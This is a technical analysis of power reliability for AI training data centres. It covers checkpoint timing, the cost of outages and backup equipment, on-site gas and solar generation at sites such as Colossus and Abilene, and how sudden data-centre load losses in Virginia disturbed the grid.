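With 1 minute to save and 180 minutes between failures, T = √360, or about 19 minutes.

| Interval (minutes) | Time spent saving | Time spent repeating work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

An operator need not use the exact optimum, since saving every 30 minutes loses only about one percentage point more time than the best interval. On the Solar Open cluster, with 18 seconds to save and 56.2 hours between failures, the rule gives 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes for most of the run, which lost 2.2% of the time instead of the 1.3% expected at 45 minutes. The average failure destroyed 0.98 hours of work.

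Saving checkpoints quickly makes a large difference. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, cites remote saves that took 30 to 40 minutes every three hours, and puts the total time lost to such checkpointing at 12% to 43% of training time.

The rule helps less at the largest scale. Meta estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each save takes 1 minute, the rule gives an interval of 6 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up a third of the time. Each failure also adds a 10-minute restart, which changing the interval does not shorten. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, points out that the goal at this scale has to be reducing downtime, while the rule deals mainly with lost work.

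Operators already save a training run's progress often because GPUs fail often. A power failure that leaves storage intact therefore destroys only the work done since the last save, however long the outage lasts.

### How often runs stop anyway

The best-known record of interruptions comes from Llama 3, the model family Meta released in 2024. During 54 days of training its largest model on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. The 180 minutes in the example comes from this rate. Newer figures are easier to compare if they refer to the same number of servers. The last column of the table assumes eight GPUs per server.

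| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B, an earlier model | 992 | 14 hours | 14 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Solar Open, 2025 | 480 | 56 hours | 7.1 |
| Meta's job in Salpekar and colleagues, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster, 2026 | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 6.4 |

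Between OPT-175B and the 32,000-GPU job, Meta cut interruptions per server by a factor of six. Solar Open's rate is higher, perhaps because the chips were new and the team ran into several early hardware and software problems.

Meta estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which is surprisingly often. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of that size would fail about every 50 minutes. A study that *SPARe* cites found that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs, so size alone should not explain the gap, but newer hardware might. At either rate, a run on that scale would stop dozens of times a day even with a perfect electricity supply, so one more stop caused by the grid hardly changes the total, as long as it is short.

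### What three losses cost

Suppose computing time is worth $2 per chip-hour, so that each hour lost on a cluster of 100,000 chips is worth $200,000. (The earlier figure of $128,000 an hour covered only the cost of building the data centre.) If a short outage destroys 10 minutes of work and restarting takes 30 minutes, the cluster loses 40 minutes of computing. In a day-long outage, it loses 24 hours, plus a little for lost work and the restart.

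Estimates of what data centers cost give a rough price for replacing destroyed chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates $24.1 billion for computing power equal to 769,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $31,300 per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates $39.3 billion for the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, or about $48,000 each. Both figures cover the whole site, so they overstate the price of the chips alone.

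| Loss | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short outage | 100,000 × $2 × 40/60 | $133,000 |
| One day without power | 100,000 × $2 × 24 | $4.8 million |
| Destruction of the chips and their site | 100,000 × $31,300 to $48,000 | $3.1 billion to $4.8 billion |

Even at the lower price, destroying the chips costs as much as 650 days without power or more than 23,000 short outages. Waiting for replacements would add to that cost, but pricing the wait at the full $2 an hour would count the chips twice, because a rental price already includes the cost of buying them.

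### How much backup is worth buying

Latitude Media puts diesel generators at about $1,000 per kilowatt and a four-hour battery at about $1,300. Covering the 131 MW facility would cost $131 million with diesel or $170 million with batteries. Over an assumed life of 15 years, the diesel generators cost $8.7 million a year, before interest, fuel and maintenance. If lost computing costs $200,000 an hour, the generators must prevent about 44 hours of it a year to break even.

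A good grid connection does not fail for that long. A supply available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. If those hours came in ten separate outages, each adding 40 minutes of lost work and restarting, the cluster would lose 15.4 hours, worth $3.1 million. At 99.99%, the supply is down for 53 minutes a year, and a single outage of that length, plus the same 40 minutes, would cost about $310,000. On these assumptions, generators for all the chips are not worth buying for an operator that only trains models.

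Whether a UPS is worth buying depends on how often the voltage sags. A UPS that prevents ten short outages a year saves $1.3 million annually, or $13 million over ten years, which justifies spending about $100 per kilowatt. Preventing one a year justifies only about $10 per kilowatt. An operator can ask the utility for its record of sags on the lines that supply the site. A small UPS for the storage system, network and cooling pumps is easier to justify than one that covers all the chips, because this equipment uses much less power and an orderly restart depends on it.

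Most of the money at risk is in the chips, and batteries and generators do little to prevent their destruction. Lowering the chance of losing the whole site by one percentage point over its life is worth $31 million to $48 million, as much as preventing 235 to 360 short outages. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of losing a site, but money saved on generators could go towards fire protection or separating the buildings.

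### What named sites have disclosed

Microsoft has followed this reasoning furthest. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Fairwater site near Atlanta, which the company chose for its reliable grid supply. The GPUs there have no on-site generation, UPS or second power feed to each server. Microsoft claims that the site can achieve 99.99% availability for the price of 99.9%, and that leaving out the equipment made construction faster. The site has batteries, but Microsoft describes their purpose as smoothing swings in power. The announcement does not explain what keeps the storage, network and cooling running in an outage.

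Amazon, by contrast, has chosen to include backup diesel generators at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI lists them in the site's permit and treats unfinished generators as a sign that a building is not yet in operation. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, and plans for one data centre in that programme include 238 emergency diesel generators. Amazon may be applying its standard design, or it may want to be able to use the chips for something other than training.

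Public accounts of backup power at Abilene conflict. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reports that the permit application describes ten gas turbines as "primary and backup power". A fact sheet from Oracle (2025), which runs the site's cloud service, states that the gas plant will ultimately serve as backup in place of diesel generators. But Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that the permits also cover 62 diesel generators. The developer, Crusoe, told Floodlight that the turbines would only provide backup, although the permits allow them to run continuously. OpenAI did not respond to Floodlight's questions.

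The plant may have begun as the main supply and become the backup once the grid connection was ready. Its turbines produce 360 MW, less than half of the 824 MW that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene's computing hardware. If the diesel generators are the usual size, they add 124 to 248 MW. That would leave part of the campus without backup unless the developer gets permission for the 41 more turbines it has applied for.

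A second Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, will have its own gas power plant. Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid* reports permits for 210 gas engines, 197 for normal operation and 13 on standby. The standby engines can replace a few that break down, but they cannot help if the gas supply fails. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, one of Malik's unnamed sources described batteries that smooth power swings and reduce strain on the turbines. None of these accounts gives the runtime of a site's UPS batteries or the amount of fuel stored there.

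### When a site needs more backup

The calculation assumes that the chips only train models. According to Tom's Hardware, two buildings at Abilene were running both training and inference (answering users' requests). Microsoft also designed Fairwater for a mix of jobs. A training run can make up lost work later, but users who get no answer will go elsewhere or stop paying. With 15.4 hours lost each year, generators would pay for themselves if a chip-hour were worth nearly $6 instead of $2, which chips that serve paying customers could plausibly reach.

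An operator can choose to protect only the chips that serve users. If they make up a fifth of the load, generators for them cost about $26 million, instead of $131 million for the full load. But the scheduling software then has to keep users' requests on the protected chips, or move them to another site within the few minutes that the UPS lasts. The operator therefore loses some of the flexibility that makes a mixed site attractive.

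The price of $2 per chip-hour may also be too low for training. Newkirk and colleagues find that AI companies put speed first when they build data centres because they fear falling behind competitors. A company that expects to lose customers if its next model is late might pay much more than $4.8 million to avoid losing a day.

Outages may also come in clusters. The Young-Daly rule assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment, but a storm can cut the power several times in a few hours. A run that restarts as soon as the voltage returns may stop again before it has saved any progress. It is sometimes better to wait until the grid is stable, which keeps the run down for longer than the outage the utility records.

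The greatest uncertainty is about the equipment inside the site. A person involved in financing AI data centres told Bloomberg that some are available only about 80% of the time, according to allAfrica. For 100,000 chips, 20% downtime would be 1,752 hours a year, worth about $350 million. The claim comes from a single unnamed source, and the article does not attribute all the downtime to electrical faults. But if it is even roughly right for some sites, those sites lose far more to failures of their own equipment than to the grid. More generators would not necessarily help, because generators are among the equipment breaking down.

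## Does generating power on site end dependence on the grid?

Some operators run their own power plant on site all year. Such a plant can keep a training run going through a grid failure if it is large enough and can run without the grid. But the operator must then secure things a grid customer can leave to others, above all a steady supply of gas. Operators often build a plant because it is quicker than waiting for a grid connection, and a plant built for that reason may offer little protection once the site is connected.

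### Three ways to supply a site

| Arrangement | If the grid fails | If the on-site plant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply with backup | Batteries take over, then diesel generators, or the run stops | No effect unless the grid is also down |
| On-site plant beside a grid connection | The plant carries what it can, provided it can run alone | The grid carries the load up to the connection's limit |
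| Full separation from the grid | No direct effect | The run stops or slows, because there is no other supply |

In the middle arrangement, which looks the safest, the on-site plant can still shut down when the grid fails. A breaker has to separate the site from the failed grid almost at once, or the plant will feed its power into the surrounding lines, overload and shut down. The site then has to match supply and demand by itself, which engineers call islanded operation. If the plant was supplying 200 MW of a 300 MW load, batteries have to provide the other 100 MW or the operator has to cut that much load immediately. A plant that shuts down completely also needs electricity from another source to restart.

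In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) simulated a 300 MW training site separating from the grid. Batteries and solar panels rated at 300 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and two 40 MVA gas turbines took over, and the supply settled after disturbances lasting milliseconds.

### Why an isolated site is hard to keep steady

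A turbine's spinning rotor sets the frequency of the current it generates. When the load exceeds the power going into the turbines, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the load drops, they speed up. The initial rate of change, in hertz per second, is

60 × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where ΔP is the sudden change in load, S is the total rating of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply that full rating.

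Suppose eight 50 MW turbines, with an H of 3 seconds, supply a site whose load jumps by 100 MW. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 100 / (2 × 3 × 400) = 2.5 hertz per second and drops from 60 to 59.4 hertz in about a quarter of a second. On a grid with 80,000 MW of similar generators running, the same jump would make the frequency fall 200 times more slowly.

Voltage needs separate control. A sudden rise in current pulls it down until the generators strengthen their magnetic fields.

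Training produces such jumps constantly because the chips work in step. In a simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, the load swings between 200 and 300 MW. Eight 40 MVA turbines had enough rated capacity for the peak, but the frequency rose as high as 61.5 hertz and stayed outside its normal range for long periods. Adding two more turbines steadied the frequency. They still advise against relying on gas turbines alone, because the repeated twisting forces shorten a turbine's life and every extra unit costs money and makes an air permit harder to get.

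A pause followed closely by a restart is harder on a generator than either change alone. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models a 2.5 MVA diesel generator with eight different settings. Depending on the settings, the generator could take a single load jump of 192 to 381 kilowatts, or about 8% to 15% of its rating, while keeping its frequency between 59.4 and 60.6 hertz and changing by no more than 1 hertz per second. If an opposite change followed at the worst moment, the safe jump fell to 69% to 75% of that size, because the governor (the device that adjusts the fuel) was still responding to the first change. When the changes were about two seconds apart, their effects no longer added up. These limits apply to one small generator, but a swing of a third of the load, as in the 300 MW simulation,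 is well beyond them.

Batteries are the usual remedy because they respond within about a tenth of a second. If a load spends equal time at 200 and 300 MW, the turbines can run steadily at 250 MW while the battery supplies 50 MW at the peaks and absorbs 50 MW in the dips. The type of inverter, the electronics between the battery and the site's AC supply, also matters. A grid-following inverter matches the voltage and frequency set by other equipment, and adding a battery with this type of inverter to the simulated turbines did not remove the large swings. A grid-forming inverter sets the voltage and frequency itself. With 200 MVA of grid-forming batteries and solar panels, four turbines were enough to keep the voltage within 5% of its normal value.

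That result shows that the system is stable, but not that it can carry the load for long. Four 40 MVA turbines provide at most about 160 MW, so at an average load of 250 MW the batteries and panels would have to supply the other 90 MW. Over a ten-hour night, when the panels produce nothing, the batteries would have to deliver 900 MWh.

Software can also smooth the load by limiting how fast the chips change their power draw, or by giving them meaningless calculations to do during pauses. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that these calculations would waste tens of millions of dollars' worth of energy a year at a gigawatt site.

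### How many turbines does a 300 MW site need?

Six 50 MW turbines are just enough to supply a 300 MW load. To keep supplying it if one turbine fails while another is down for maintenance, the site needs eight, an arrangement known as N+2. That makes 400 MW of capacity, a third more than the load.

The value of each spare turbine depends on how often turbines are out of service. The following figures assume that each turbine is unavailable 5% of the time and that outages are independent.

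| Turbines | Capacity (MW) | Capacity above the load | Hours a year with less than 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 0% | 2,321 |
| 7 | 350 | 17% | 389 |
| 8 | 400 | 33% | 51 |
| 9 | 450 | 50% | 6 |

On these assumptions, the site needs nine turbines to do better than a 99.9% grid supply, which is down for about 9 hours a year. This comparison slightly understates the advantage of turbines, because a grid failure cuts all power, whereas a site with one turbine too few still has 250 MW and can keep training at reduced speed. But turbine outages are not really independent, because a break in the gas supply stops all nine at once.

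Smaller units need less spare capacity. Thirty-five 10 MW gas engines with the same 5% unavailability would have only 17% extra capacity, yet would fall short for 64 hours a year, about as often as the eight turbines. At the planned Stargate site in Shackelford County, the 13 standby engines cover the average number out of service only if each of the 210 engines is unavailable no more than about 6% of the time.

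Even with spare turbines, output drops suddenly when a running unit fails. With one of the eight down for maintenance, the other seven carry 43 MW each. If one of them trips, the remaining six have to go up to 50 MW each. Ghosh and colleagues give a ramp rate of 10% to 15% of a turbine's rating per minute, so the increase takes about 60 to 90 seconds. A battery covering the gap has to deliver 43 MW at first but only about half a megawatt-hour in total. If the spare turbine is switched off and needs ten minutes to start, the battery has to supply about 8 MWh.

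### What the plant depends on

Gas is difficult to store in useful amounts because a cubic metre at ordinary pressure holds only about as much energy as a litre of diesel. At 40% efficiency, a 300 MW plant burns about 1.7 million cubic metres a day, so in practice it relies on uninterrupted delivery by pipeline. Many of the compressors that move gas along the pipeline burn gas from the line, but others have electric motors. A site that depends on electric compressors can lose its fuel in the same grid failure that its generators were meant to protect against. An operator can ask the pipeline company which kind serves its route and what backup power the electric ones have.

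Power stations on the grid also burn gas. In a cold spell, when homes need more gas for heating, a shortage could affect them and the on-site plant at the same time. Turbines that can switch to a liquid fuel stored on site reduce this risk.

A destroyed turbine can take years to replace. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines, while Ghosh and colleagues give 18 to 24 months for smaller, factory-assembled units. Running turbines also takes specialist crews and spare parts. Some plants need a lot of water, especially combined-cycle plants, which use the turbines' exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. A grid customer leaves all this to the power producers. An isolated site must also defend the controls that balance its power supply and demand against intrusion.

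Solar panels need no fuel, but bad weather can leave a site short of power for days. Newkirk and colleagues find that the cost of a solar and battery system depends much more on the worst five-day stretch of weather than on the yearly amount of sunshine. In their comparison, power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) at a site in Colorado and $0.61 at a foggy site in northern California that gets nearly the same annual sunlight.

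### Plant bought for speed and plant bought for resilience

Building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months, but the grid side of a project can take 5 to 10 years, according to Song and colleagues. They give total waits of about 2.5 years in Dallas, 7 in Virginia and 10 in Amsterdam. Many operators must therefore choose between on-site power now and grid power years later. Some grid operators also favour or require on-site generation. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required new data centres of 10 MVA or more to provide generation on site or nearby.

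Ghosh and colleagues propose building in phases. A site could start on turbines and batteries after about 24 months, add its large transformers by month 36, and connect to the grid between months 48 and 60. The operator would then remove most of the turbines and keep a few for emergencies.

An operator that buys turbines to start sooner sizes them for the load it wants to run before the grid connection is ready. It may decide against spare turbines, since a training run that sometimes slows down is better than none. For the 300 MW site, it might install six or seven turbines. Once the grid connection is ready, the campus may grow far beyond what the turbines can supply.

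An operator that buys on-site generators for resilience first works out which load must keep running if the grid fails. At a site with a reliable grid connection, that might be 60 MW for storage, essential cooling and the chips that serve users. Two 50 MW turbines could supply it, with a third as a spare, but they would need fuel stored on site and controls that can separate them from a failing grid. Even a larger plant could leave the site with no power in a grid failure if it lacked these features.

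### What off-grid power would cost

Newkirk and colleagues compared grid supply with three off-grid designs across the continental United States. One uses gas turbines with diesel backup. The other two combine solar panels with batteries, one distributing the power as AC and the other as DC. Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so the all-DC design avoids several conversions and costs 18% less on average than the AC version. For a facility with 100,000 GPUs in West Texas, it delivers power at $0.27 per kWh, compared with $0.33 for AC.

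Grid power is usually much cheaper than power generated on site, at less than $0.06 per kWh in East Texas and Georgia, so energy costs alone would rarely justify leaving the grid. Gas plants become cheaper per kWh as they grow, and in eastern Colorado they match the cost of the all-DC solar design at around 30 MW.

The ranking changes when the study includes the value of the computing lost while a site waits for power, at $2.40 an hour for each idle GPU. The gas plant's four years are a 36-month wait for turbines plus 12 months of construction, which is the 30% of a 40-month project that cannot start until the turbines arrive.

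| Supply | Time to build | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if a gas plant takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

A rough calculation shows why speed matters. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for a year costs $2.1 billion. The facility draws roughly 100 MW on average, so paying $0.27 instead of $0.06 per kWh adds about $180 million a year. Starting one year earlier would therefore cover more than 11 years of the extra power cost, before interest.

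The price of an idle GPU is the weakest part of this argument. A rental price has to cover the cost of the chips, but an operator that knows power is years away can postpone buying them and lose only the profit they would have earned. At the earlier estimate of $11,250 per GPU per year for building a data centre, construction and chips cost about $1.28 an hour, which leaves $1.12 of the $2.40 rental price. Solar and the grid break even at $1.61 in the median location, so on this reckoning the grid would be the better choice in more than half the country. A company racing its competitors may still value an early start far more highly.

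The comparison also favours the grid by leaving out the cost of grid upgrades. It assumes a mature market for large DC equipment, which favours solar because manufacturers do not yet sell some of that equipment.

The off-grid designs only have to meet the full load in 99% of hours, which allows about 88 hours of shortfall a year, ten times the downtime of a 99.9% grid supply. Newkirk and colleagues find that improving from 90% to 99% saves computing worth about $0.20 per kWh, but that the extra computing gained by reaching 99.9% is not worth the added expense in any of the climate zones they tested. For training alone, their results support leaving the grid as a way to start sooner but not as a way to avoid outages.

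### Colossus: from turbines to the grid, twice

xAI, now part of SpaceX, used on-site power at Colossus 1 in Memphis to start quickly. Temporary generators ran there while the local utility prepared the first 150 MW of grid supply and xAI paid for a new substation, Fortune (2025) reported. By May 2025 the site had that supply plus 150 MW of batteries for outages and periods of peak demand, and xAI was removing the temporary turbines, according to the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The batteries could replace the whole grid supply, but the announcement did not give their running time. Some turbines stayed, since regulators permitted 15 of them until 2027, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

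*xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), a blog summary of a CNBC documentary, gives a different reason for the move to the grid. According to this account, xAI planned to run Colossus without grid power, but the load damaged the turbines. The simulations make such damage plausible, and the site's batteries serve partly to absorb swings in power demand during training. But the claim is second-hand, and xAI was already paying for a substation while its temporary generators ran, so it had planned early on to use grid power.

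Colossus 2 followed a similar path on a larger scale. In August 2025 the head of the Memphis utility expected the grid to supply little of xAI's power (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*). The data centre opened in January 2026 and relied on turbines, most of them just across the state line in Mississippi. Reuters counted 59 turbines without federal air permits, about twice as many as xAI had acknowledged (*Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*). The company and state regulators argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile and would stay for less than a year. Civil rights groups sued to stop the turbines.

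Mississippi has since permitted 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, and xAI has agreed to remove 69 turbines over a year. Analysts cited in ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* estimate that Colossus 2 has about 2.5 GW of turbines but permission to use only half of that. A regulator or a court could therefore cut off as much power as a major equipment failure would, although with more warning.

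In late 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm that figure (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). The gas plant is meant to remain the main source of power, according to company filings described in IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电*.

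If the site's load stayed at 1.2 GW, the new supply would make it more resilient, because the permanent gas plant could carry the whole load, though without spares. But Skidmore reports that two more buildings will raise the site's capacity to 1.7 GW. At that load, losing the grid would leave the site with about 70% of the power it needs, and losing the gas plant would leave it with less than 60%. Batteries could cover the shortfall only until they ran out. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a satellite image from July showed 720 large Tesla battery units in Memphis, but xAI has disclosed few details about them.

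### Abilene: a starter plant that became backup

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was also due to start on gas and then connect to the grid as it grew, according to Epoch AI. This could explain why some descriptions call its turbines the main supply and others call them backup. The full campus would draw nearly 1,000 MW, including cooling and other overheads, and the turbines' 360 MW would cover just over a third of that. In a long grid failure, the operator could use the turbines to power the chips that serve users and let the training runs stop at a checkpoint.

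## How do training sites and the grid endanger each other?

A large data centre can also disturb the grid in two ways. Its whole load can disappear in a fraction of a second when its UPS switches to batteries, and its demand can swing as thousands of chips compute and communicate in step. Load loss, a sudden and unplanned drop in the power that customers draw, has already happened on a large scale in Virginia. There is less public evidence about demand swings, and regulators have so far concentrated on load loss.

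### How a short circuit leaves the grid with too much power

A fault on a high-voltage line pulls down the voltage for many kilometres around until circuit breakers disconnect the line. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, caused by lightning or a branch, so after a pause the breakers automatically close again to test the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. A single broken line can therefore cause several dips within a minute or two.

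When the grid's voltage dips, UPS units in the area switch to their batteries. The chips keep running, but the grid loses their load while its power stations still produce as much power as before. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes how frequency and voltage then rise. The frequency rises because the surplus energy speeds up the generators' rotors, and the voltage rises because the lines carry less power and so lose less voltage along the way. Utilities connect banks of capacitors to support the voltage under heavy load, and when the load disappears these banks push it too high. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not of as much demand.

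### July 2024: three dips in a minute

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, uses NERC's investigation to reconstruct the sequence. The breakers at the two ends of the line tried to reconnect it at different moments, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

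About 1,500 MW of load left the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* found that all of it belonged to data centres, whose own equipment, rather than the utility's, had disconnected it.

Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip. Some data centres have a control scheme that counts voltage disturbances. After three within a minute, it typically switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in a set of NERC slides, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The scheme makes sense if repeated dips mean the grid is about to fail, but these dips came from one line whose breakers were working as designed. The load stayed off the grid for hours.

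The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and grid operators had to disconnect capacitor banks to lower it.

### July 2026: a second wave

The next large event began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion, the local utility, suspects that badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* presents Dominion's preliminary findings alongside those of Wharton (2026), an engineering manager at PJM, which runs the largest US grid. The breakers cleared every fault within two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

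McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. Some accounts, including Henry's *Large Load Risk*, put the loss of demand at roughly 3,000 MW. PJM later put it at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history. Dominion's figure is 3,869 MW, or 22% of the demand in its area just before the fault.

According to PJM, the load disconnected in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW from the grid, which raised the voltage so much that data centres drawing another 1,099 MW also disconnected. If that is right, some data centres disconnected because others had, and a larger first wave could have caused a larger second one.

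The timing is not entirely clear. Dominion puts the second wave at 7:57:40, ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so another dip may have contributed. But PJM's measurements show nearly the whole drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute earlier. Differences between the companies' measuring systems might explain the gap. Dominion also reported that one data centre fed current back into the fault three times, which is a separate danger.

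| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failed lightning arrester | Conductor pulled out of its sleeve |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 to 3,900 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to normal | Frequency settled in 4 minutes | Imbalance back within limits in 9 minutes |
| Return of the load | Most of it after hours | Within 30 minutes |

An event of about 1,500 MW also occurred in the same area in February 2025. The published findings on Virginia don't identify what the data centres were computing, and slides from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, in a conference collection from NERC (2026), attribute most of the Texas events since 2023 to cryptocurrency mines alone. These events therefore show what happens when many large sites have similar protection, but they don't show that training clusters were responsible.

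### How close did the grid come to failing?

Dividing the lost load by the rise in frequency gives a rough measure of the grid's tolerance. It was about 32,000 MW per hertz in 2024 (1,500 MW / 0.047 Hz) and about 41,000 in 2026 (3,800 MW / 0.092 Hz). At those rates, the grid would have to lose 19,000 to 25,000 MW of load to reach 60.6 Hz, the upper limit used in the generator study by Yang and colleagues.

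PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The estimate assumes that frequency keeps rising in proportion to the loss, and the data centres are unlikely to all switch away at once. Still, it suggests that frequency was not close to a dangerous level in either event but could become a concern within a few years. The same loss would matter more on a smaller grid, such as Texas's.

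Voltage is probably the more immediate problem. It rises most near the load that disconnected, where other data centres are concentrated, and equipment that disconnects because of high voltage raises it further. In 2026, grid operators and the automatic disconnection of capacitor banks brought the voltage down.

### Is there really a conflict between the site and the grid?

A single operator appears to lose nothing by switching to batteries early, because its chips keep running. A dip that reaches the chips can cost a 100,000-chip cluster about $133,000 in lost work and restart time. One site's disconnection also has too small an effect on the grid to notice. On a grid with a frequency response of 40,000 MW per hertz, losing a 100 MW site raises the frequency by only 0.0025 Hz. Each operator therefore has little reason to change its settings alone, although it would be better off if the others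 changed theirs.

The site's need for protection is easy to reconcile with the grid's need for steady demand, at least during short dips. Server power supplies cannot bridge a deep dip for long, so the UPS must take over. But the six faults of 2024 lasted less than 0.4 seconds in total. Even if a UPS had stayed on batteries for ten seconds each time, it would have used only one minute of a five-minute battery. The harm to the grid occurred mainly in the hours that followed, when the chips no longer needed protection.

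Ride-through (staying connected to the grid during a brief disturbance) can therefore allow the batteries to help during the dip, provided the site resumes drawing grid power soon afterwards. The site should restore its load at a controlled rate, because thousands of megawatts returning at once would disturb the grid again just as the power stations had adjusted to the loss of that load.

These settings are hard to get right because they have to match how the utility's breakers reconnect a line after a fault. If the six faults of 2024 were evenly spaced, they came about 16 seconds apart, and a counter that looked back only 30 seconds would never have reached three. In 2026, however, the line faulted, reconnected and failed again almost at once, then failed twice more within the next 21 seconds, so the same counter would have switched the site to backup power. Savalia asks utilities to publish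 how the breakers on the relevant lines reconnect, because data centre engineers cannot coordinate their settings with an undisclosed sequence.

Some conflict remains even with good coordination. A site that stays connected accepts more risk that high voltage will damage its equipment. An operator also cannot tell at the third dip whether the grid is about to recover or collapse. Older sites may be unable to comply quickly. Diesel rotary systems, which use a spinning machine in place of a battery UPS, typically need someone to switch them back by hand. Savalia concedes that some existing equipment cannot ride through and that some design changes take years.

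Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, believes data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Savalia largely agrees, but he wants the industry to propose its own settings before regulators impose them, a position that suits his employer. Both compare data centres to wind and solar plants, whose inverters used to disconnect during minor faults. Grid operators first issued voluntary guidance, and mandatory standards followed.

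### Why training makes demand swing

Training can disturb the grid even when no line fails. In each training step, the chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange gradients, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that these swings grow with the size of the training job. It warns that they could damage grid equipment if they occur at one of the grid's critical frequencies. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3, for example when all the chips waited for a checkpoint to finish.

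NERC has also observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" from large loads, as quoted in POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. The statement covers computing loads in general, so it does not show how often training runs cause the oscillations.

The rhythm matters because generators on a grid behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, groups of distant power stations swing against each other at natural rates, typically between once a second and once every ten seconds. The swings normally die away. If a load pushes at the same rate, each push adds to the last, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. In a simple model the swing becomes

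1 / (2ζ)

times as large as it would be under a constant push of the same size. The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the swing dies away. With a ζ of 5%, the multiplier is 10.

Even a training step of 20 seconds can cause this, because a load that jumps abruptly also contains faster components. Suppose a site alternates between 200 and 300 MW, spending ten seconds at each. Its demand can be broken down into smooth waves that repeat once, three times, five times and so on every 20 seconds. The wave that repeats n times has an amplitude of 200 / (πn) MW, so the slowest wave is about 64 MW and the one that repeats every four seconds is about 13 MW. If the grid had a natural rate of once every four seconds and a ζ of 5%, it would respond to those 13 MW as strongly as to a constant push of about 130 MW.

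A single site rarely acts directly on a whole grid, so the real effect would usually be much smaller. It depends on where the site is and which generators are running, so power swings at a frequency that is harmless one day may be harmful the next.

Ordinary chip failures produce larger drops in load than the alternation within a step. In fully synchronous training, a 100,000-GPU cluster stops dozens of times a day, and each stop removes most of the computing load. Restarting only the affected replica, as Meta does, would therefore reduce these sudden drops as well as lost training time. An intruder with access to the scheduling software might also be able to cause load swings deliberately.

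### Smoothing the swings

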